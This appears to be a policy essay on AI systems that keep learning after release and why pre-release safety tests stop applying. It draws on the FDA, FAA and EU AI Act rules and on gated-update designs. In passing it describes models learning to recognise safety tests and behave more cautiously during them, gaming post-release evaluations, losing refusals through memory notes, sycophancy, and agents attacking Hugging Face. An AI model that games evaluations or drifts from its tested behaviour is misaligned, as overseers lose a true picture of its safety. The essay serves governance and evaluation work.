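When a company tests a model before release, the results describe the version it tested. If the weights then change with use, people soon work with a version nobody has tested, and it can move further from the tested one with every update. This is the main safety argument for locked systems, which change only when their maker releases a new version. Adaptive systems change through use, without a new release. Regulators allow them even in medicine, but they want to know in advance what may change and how the maker will check it.

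### CodeBot after six months

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) illustrates its argument with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malicious software, gives only limited help with known security holes, and writes secure code by default. If the developer freezes the weights, those findings hold until the next version, which gets its own tests. The alternative is a CodeBot whose weights update whenever a user accepts, rejects, or corrects a suggestion.

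Six months later, the second CodeBot may behave quite differently, even though nobody attacked it or intended it to change. Security researchers have discussed vulnerabilities with it for legitimate reasons, and it has become better at exploiting them. Users have objected to its refusals, and most of those who said they were security professionals were telling the truth, so CodeBot has learned that people who object usually deserve help, and it refuses less often. It may also have learned to recognise formal safety tests by their style and to be more cautious during them.

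The story is invented, but Shao and colleagues did measure drops in refusals after models trained on harmless problems. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* raises another possibility that would be harder to spot. Safety training teaches a model to react to categories such as deception or harm. If later learning changes what the model treats as deception, the safety training may no longer cover a request the model used to refuse.

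The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a model that learns from every conversation also learns from any tests the developer runs after release. It may then get better at passing the tests without getting safer. The developer could avoid the simplest form of this problem by testing a copy with learning switched off and keeping the test conversations out of the training data.

### How a frozen agent can outgrow its test

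A test of a frozen model can still miss faults. OpenAI's approval tests for GPT-4o didn't measure sycophancy, so the company released a version that was already sycophantic. Test results can also go out of date while the weights stay the same, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its notes, tools and instructions.

The Oxford group treats memory separately because a harmful document is easier to remove than a harmful pattern in the weights, but that doesn't make the original test any more valid. In the experiment with stored coding strategies, the agent came to refuse far fewer requests for malicious software even though its weights didn't change. If the evaluators had tested that agent only with an empty memory, their report would have been badly wrong three rounds later.

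A company that sells an agent with a memory therefore needs to test it with a full memory. It could load copies of the agent with several months of notes from simulated customers, including careless and hostile ones, and run the safety tests on those copies. This would cover the kinds of notes the testers thought of. It would also show whether a single bad note can make the agent comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, and the company could then guard against this in the harness.

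### The chance of at least one bad update

Suppose each update to a model has a 0.1 per cent chance of introducing a serious fault, independently of the others, and nobody tests the updates. The chance that 1,000 updates include at least one such fault is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

or 63 per cent. At the fastest pace Cursor reported for Composer, one version every five hours, 1,000 updates would take about seven months. (Cursor does test its updates.) The 0.1 per cent is an assumption, since no company has published a real fault rate, but the calculation shows how a risk that looks negligible for one update becomes likely over many.

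If tests catch nine faults out of ten before release, the chance of releasing a fault falls to 0.01 per cent per update and to about 10 per cent over 1,000 updates.

However, the updates are probably not independent. Successive updates start from nearly the same model and use the same reward, so one flaw in the reward could affect hundreds of them. Faults would then come in clusters, so the chance of at least one fault would be lower than 63 per cent, but a developer who found one could expect to find more. The formula also doesn't account for later updates that repair earlier faults.

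The formula also assumes that each fault comes from one identifiable update. In the models that trained on their own problems, safety declined gradually over 200 steps, and each step could have passed a test that checked only for sudden declines. When small losses add up, counting faulty updates underestimates the danger.

Releasing less often doesn't remove the risk either. Four large releases, each with a 22 per cent chance of a serious fault, would give the same 63 per cent chance of at least one. A large release changes more at once, so it may well be more likely to have a fault than a small update. But a company can spend weeks testing each of four releases, which it can't do for each of 1,000 updates.

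### Why engineers prefer one fixed copy

A company would have practical reasons to freeze its model even without the safety argument. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so personal copies for a million users would need 140 petabytes. Adapters of 100 megabytes each would reduce that to 100 terabytes. Speed is a bigger obstacle, because a processor could no longer read one set of weights from memory and use it for many users' requests at once.

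A single large customer might still find a personal model worthwhile. The *Continual Learning Overhang* essay compares the model's price with the $200,000 or more a company pays a senior engineer each year. For products with millions of users, running costs are at least as plausible a reason as safety concerns for not releasing models that continue to learn, though a column in Mint, an Indian newspaper, supposes that safety is probably the only reason.

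Frozen weights also make faults easier to reproduce. When a developer reports that an agent deleted the wrong file, an engineer can load the same version, supply the same context and try again. She may need several attempts because a language model's output is partly random. But if the model had been updated 50 times since the report and the fault didn't recur, she couldn't tell whether an update had fixed it or it was just rare. Soar researchers who ran their agents with learning switched off had similar reasons.

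Frozen weights also make privacy easier to protect. If a customer's password or medical history enters a shared model's weights, the model might reproduce it for a stranger. A company can delete a note stored outside the model when a customer asks, but to remove the same information from the weights, it may have to go back to a version from before the conversation and repeat all later training without it.

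Finally, a company can return a frozen system to an earlier version. OpenAI could withdraw the sycophantic version of GPT-4o because the previous version still existed and people knew how it behaved. Engineers can save copies of an adaptive system too, but before restoring one they have to work out when the fault began.

### Medical devices and changes agreed in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices, including software that diagnoses disease or guides treatment, before companies can sell them. Its 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, defined a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result each time it receives the same input and doesn't change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so the same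 input may produce a different output later. The AI software the FDA had authorised by then was typically locked.

The FDA's definition fits an X-ray classifier better than a language agent. A frozen language model can give two different answers to the same question because it picks its words partly at random. The repository agent's model has fixed weights, but the agent responds differently to the same request on day 2 because of its notes. Someone applying the definition would have to decide whether it covers the model alone or the whole agent.

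The paper also split adaptation into two stages, learning and updating. The algorithm first learns how to change, for example from new cases added to its training data. The update happens only when the maker deploys the changed version. A device can learn from every patient while its users keep getting the version the FDA reviewed.

For changes after release, the FDA proposed that a manufacturer submit a plan along with the original device. The plan would state how the software might change and how the manufacturer would keep it safe as it changed. A plan for software that tracks the healing of scars couldn't be extended to diagnosing melanoma from the same kind of image, because a mistake there would be far more serious. The 2019 paper was only for discussion, but Congress gave such plans a legal basis in December 2022. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined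 Change Control Plan* (2024) describes what they should contain.

The last column of this table applies the three parts to an invented program that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays.

| Part of the plan | What the FDA recommends | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each specific change, the reason for it, how often it will happen, whether it is automatic, and whether it reaches all devices or only some | Retrain every three months on new X-rays to find more cases, with the same update for every hospital |
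| Modification protocol | How the maker will collect data, retrain, test, release and monitor, with pass marks set in advance | Test each version on X-rays from hospitals that supplied no training data |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together | Finding more cases may also produce more false alarms |

If a new version misses its pass marks and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the change out. It must also keep its test data away from the people and programs that train the model, to protect against the problem the Oxford group raised, in which a system learns the test.

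The FDA wants manufacturers to compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version. Suppose the pneumonia program finds 90 per cent of cases, and the test lets each version do up to half a percentage point worse than the last. After 12 quarterly updates, the program could be down to 84 per cent without ever failing the test, but a comparison with the original would reveal the loss.

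The guidance isn't binding, and a manufacturer may propose another approach. But once the FDA has authorised a plan, departing from it can have legal consequences, including seizure of the device. The agency issued a new edition of the guidance in August 2025. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the new edition keeps the three parts, and any change outside the plan still requires a new submission.

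The rules permit automatic updates, which the FDA calls "continuous learning". The agency says these updates add complexity. It suggests that manufacturers limit how far an automatic update can go and advises them to discuss their plans early. It also distinguishes updates for every device from local ones, such as a version adapted to one hospital's patients. For local updates, the manufacturer has to explain which conditions justify the difference.

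Such a plan would be hard to write for a language agent. The FDA recommends that a plan include a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, all within the device's intended use. The pneumonia program does one task, and doctors can establish the right answer for each X-ray. If an agent learns from whatever its users ask, its developer can't list in advance what it will learn. The developer might still write a plan for one narrow part, such as the component that predicts whether a programmer will accept a suggestion.

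### Aircraft systems that have learned and systems still learning

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separates "learned" from "learning" AI in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. A learned system is static and the designer controls what it does, while a learning system adapts as it operates. Some specialists call these offline and online learning, but the FAA avoided the terms because "online" might suggest an internet connection.

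Machine learning is already a challenge for aviation, even when the learning ends before the aircraft flies. The usual safety methods rely on a designer being able to explain every aspect of a system, which nobody can do for a large neural network. Urban Air Mobility News reports that the FAA still believes designers can establish the safety of this "learned" AI during design and validation. AI that keeps learning in operation needs separate methods because it "may adapt in a manner that degrades performance", according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*.

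The distinction also affects who is responsible. The FAA holds the designer and maintainer accountable for an AI system's behaviour unless the law assigns that responsibility elsewhere. A designer can more easily accept this responsibility for a system that stays the same after delivery than for one that changes as it flies. An airline could still send flight data back to the designer, who could train and test a new version on the ground. The design could then keep improving while each aircraft carried a learned system.

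The agency plans to start with uses where failure does less harm. It suggests gaining experience on experimental aircraft and small drones before anyone has to provide the assurance required for scheduled passenger flights.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. The first proposal covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works with them (Level 2), according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). A second, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. The levels describe how a system and its users share the work, so they don't determine whether the system may keep learning. A Level 1 assistant could be frozen or could adapt during a flight.

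### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest product requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help select job applicants. It allows these systems to keep learning after release, but Article 15 requires developers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, feedback loops in which biased outputs might influence later inputs.

Suppose a recruitment program ranks applicants, an employer interviews only the top ten, and the program learns from which of them did well in the job. It gets no data on how the lower-ranked applicants would have done. If it initially underrates applicants who have changed careers, few of them will get interviews, and the program will collect almost no evidence of its error. The developer could reduce this problem by having the employer interview some applicants regardless of rank.

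Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines such a modification as a change after release that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

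Under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance. The provider has to describe these changes in the technical documentation, along with the measures that will keep the system compliant. If the documentation for the recruitment program provides for monthly retraining within set accuracy limits, the provider can retrain it without a new assessment. But the provider needs a new assessment for an unplanned change to the program's intended purpose, such as using it to choose which employees to dismiss.

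This is close to the FDA's approach, although the Act gives much less detail about what a plan should contain. The high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with high-risk uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

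Most coding agents aren't high-risk under the Act. The general-purpose models inside them are covered by separate rules, which presume that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The column in Mint objects that the amount of computation will be a poor guide to the risk of models that keep learning. A small model could become very capable in one field through use while staying far below any threshold.

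### Who answers for what a model learns

In the same column, a technology lawyer proposes a division of responsibility. The column describes a hypothetical law firm whose model learns from every opinion and correction its lawyers write. The model could become better than any general one at interpreting the law, and also at finding loopholes for criminals. A hospital's model might learn which treatments could kill a patient without detection. Tests before release couldn't find either harmful ability, because the models wouldn't have it yet.

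He compares the developer to an electricity company, whose liability ends at the customer's meter. The developer would have to build safety measures that survive further learning. The organisation using the model would then be strictly liable for any harm caused by what the model had learned, whatever precautions the organisation had taken.

Strict liability would give the hospital a strong reason to control its training data, which it knows better than the developer does. But the hospital can't inspect a model's weights the way a household can hire an electrician to inspect its wiring, and the developer designed the learning procedure that turned the hospital's records into new behaviour. If a fault in that procedure made the model stop refusing requests it was trained to refuse, the hospital would be liable for a mistake it had no way to find. A fairer rule might depend on whether the harm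 came from the data or from the learning procedure.

### When to test a changed model again

AI companies have faced a version of this problem for years, because they keep improving models between major releases. In its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic called for a new assessment when a model's effective compute had risen fourfold, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Effective compute accounts for better training methods as well as more computation. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

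OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 used no such numbers. It covered smaller updates if they brought an unexpectedly large gain in capability. It also covered changes in how people could use a model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, if those changes meant the earlier report no longer reasonably applied. Anthropic comprehensively rewrote its own policy in February 2026, and in August 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its rules after its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

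The triggers were designed to detect when a model might have gained a dangerous ability, and they are less suited to detecting a loss of safe behavior. The 200 steps of self-training that made Shao's models less safe used far too little computation to count as a fourfold increase. A time limit would eventually catch such a change, but a model that updates every five hours would go through about 440 versions in three months.

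The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests "drift bounds", which would require a new evaluation whenever a model moved too far from its tested state. It is hard to decide how to measure that distance. Suppose a developer compares a model's answers to 10,000 requests drawn from ordinary use, ten of which ask for help with serious crimes. If the model used to refuse those ten and now complies, 99.9 per cent of its answers may still be unchanged. A useful limit would have to give rare, dangerous requests far more weight than common ones.

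The group also proposes monitoring the model's internal features. If researchers knew which 50 features produced its refusals, a program could check them after every batch of updates and perhaps detect a change before it affected behaviour. This would also take less work than trying thousands of prompts. The group acknowledges that the tools for this don't exist yet, since current methods describe a model that isn't changing. Developers would also still need to test behaviour, because a feature could remain intact while the rest of the model learned to bypass it.

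### Learning continuously and updating through a gate

A developer can let a deployed system gather lessons continuously but require each change to pass a check before it reaches users. This is a middle course between a model that never learns and one that changes without supervision. Suppose a coding agent handles 100,000 sessions a day and overwrites the user's unsaved work in 20 of them.

1. **Collect experience.** The harness records sessions and their outcomes while the current model stays fixed. Engineers remove private information and set some sessions aside for testing.
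2. **Train a candidate.** They update a separate copy of the model, using the sessions in which it lost people's work.
3. **Run fixed tests.** The candidate attempts the same coding tasks and harmful requests as earlier versions. Engineers compare it with both the current model and the first one, using pass marks they set before training.
4. **Release it to a few users.** The candidate handles 1 per cent of sessions, or 1,000 a day.
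5. **Monitor the results.** Engineers look for lost files, complaints, reversed edits and changes in how often the agent refuses or asks questions.
6. **Expand or restore.** If the results are good, the candidate replaces the current model. If not, the harness sends everyone back to the old version, which is still running.

The small release has to last long enough to reveal a problem. A new fault that appears once in every 1,000 sessions has a 95 per cent chance of occurring at least once in 3,000 sessions, which the small release takes three days to reach. By then the fault will have affected about three sessions, compared with 300 if everyone had received the candidate at once. Engineers might still not notice it, just as Composer's habit of asking questions to avoid risky edits was hard to see in any single session.

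Tests become less reliable when they are reused, because engineers who train many candidates and release whichever pass will sometimes pick one that happens to do well on those tasks. Engineers can keep a second set of tests for occasional use and add new tests after each incident. They still have to keep the old tests, or a slow decline from the first version could go unnoticed.

The gate works best when many people share a model. If a million users had their own adapters and a full set of tests took an hour on one processor, testing a single round of updates would take a million processor-hours. A company would have to run shorter tests on each adapter or limit what personal learning could change. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limits of this kind, with stable components for safety behaviour and others that may learn. No one yet knows how to separate the two cleanly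 in an ordinary language model, where the same weights contribute to both.

Notes can go through lighter checks. The banking agents saved a lesson only after a program had checked the outcome, and GitHub's assistant compares its memories with the current code. A harness could also rerun a few safety tests whenever an agent's notes grow by a certain amount.

### The harm done by waiting

Users keep the old version while an update is being tested. If testing takes seven days, the coding agent will overwrite unsaved work in another 140 sessions before users get the correction. A Soar agent, by contrast, can use a new rule on its next decision.

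Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on what the gate might catch. Let $e$ be the number of sessions the known error harms each day, $d$ the delay in days, $p$ the chance that the candidate has a fault the gate would stop, and $h$ the number of sessions that fault would harm if the candidate went straight to everyone. If the two kinds of harm are equally serious, waiting is better when

$$p \times h > e \times d$$

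Suppose a faulty candidate would harm 2,000 sessions a day and engineers would take three days to notice, so $h$ is 6,000. The known error harms 140 sessions during the delay, so waiting is better if the chance $p$ of such a fault is above 2.3 per cent. If the known error harmed 500 sessions a day, the threshold would rise to 58 per cent, and the developer should probably shorten the tests. She would have to estimate $p$ from how often earlier candidates had failed.

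The harm from leaving a known error in place and the harm from a bad update are often unequal. A known error could cause the pneumonia program to miss cases every day, while a bad update might produce false alarms that doctors can check. Reviewing each significant change separately could leave patients with the older version for longer. This is part of the case for the FDA's change plans, which let a manufacturer settle the tests in advance and release a correction once it passes them.

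Companies have chosen very different delays before applying what they learn from users, from about five hours for Composer to ten months for BlenderBot. The longer wait gave Meta time for safety work on BlenderBot, but lessons from the chatbot's first users went unused for months.

A developer can often limit the harm from a known error while the permanent correction is being tested. She could have the harness save a copy of every file before the agent edits it, or switch off the feature that causes the error. OpenAI's stopgap change to GPT-4o's system prompt served the same purpose. These changes need testing too, but they are much easier to read and reverse than an update to the weights.
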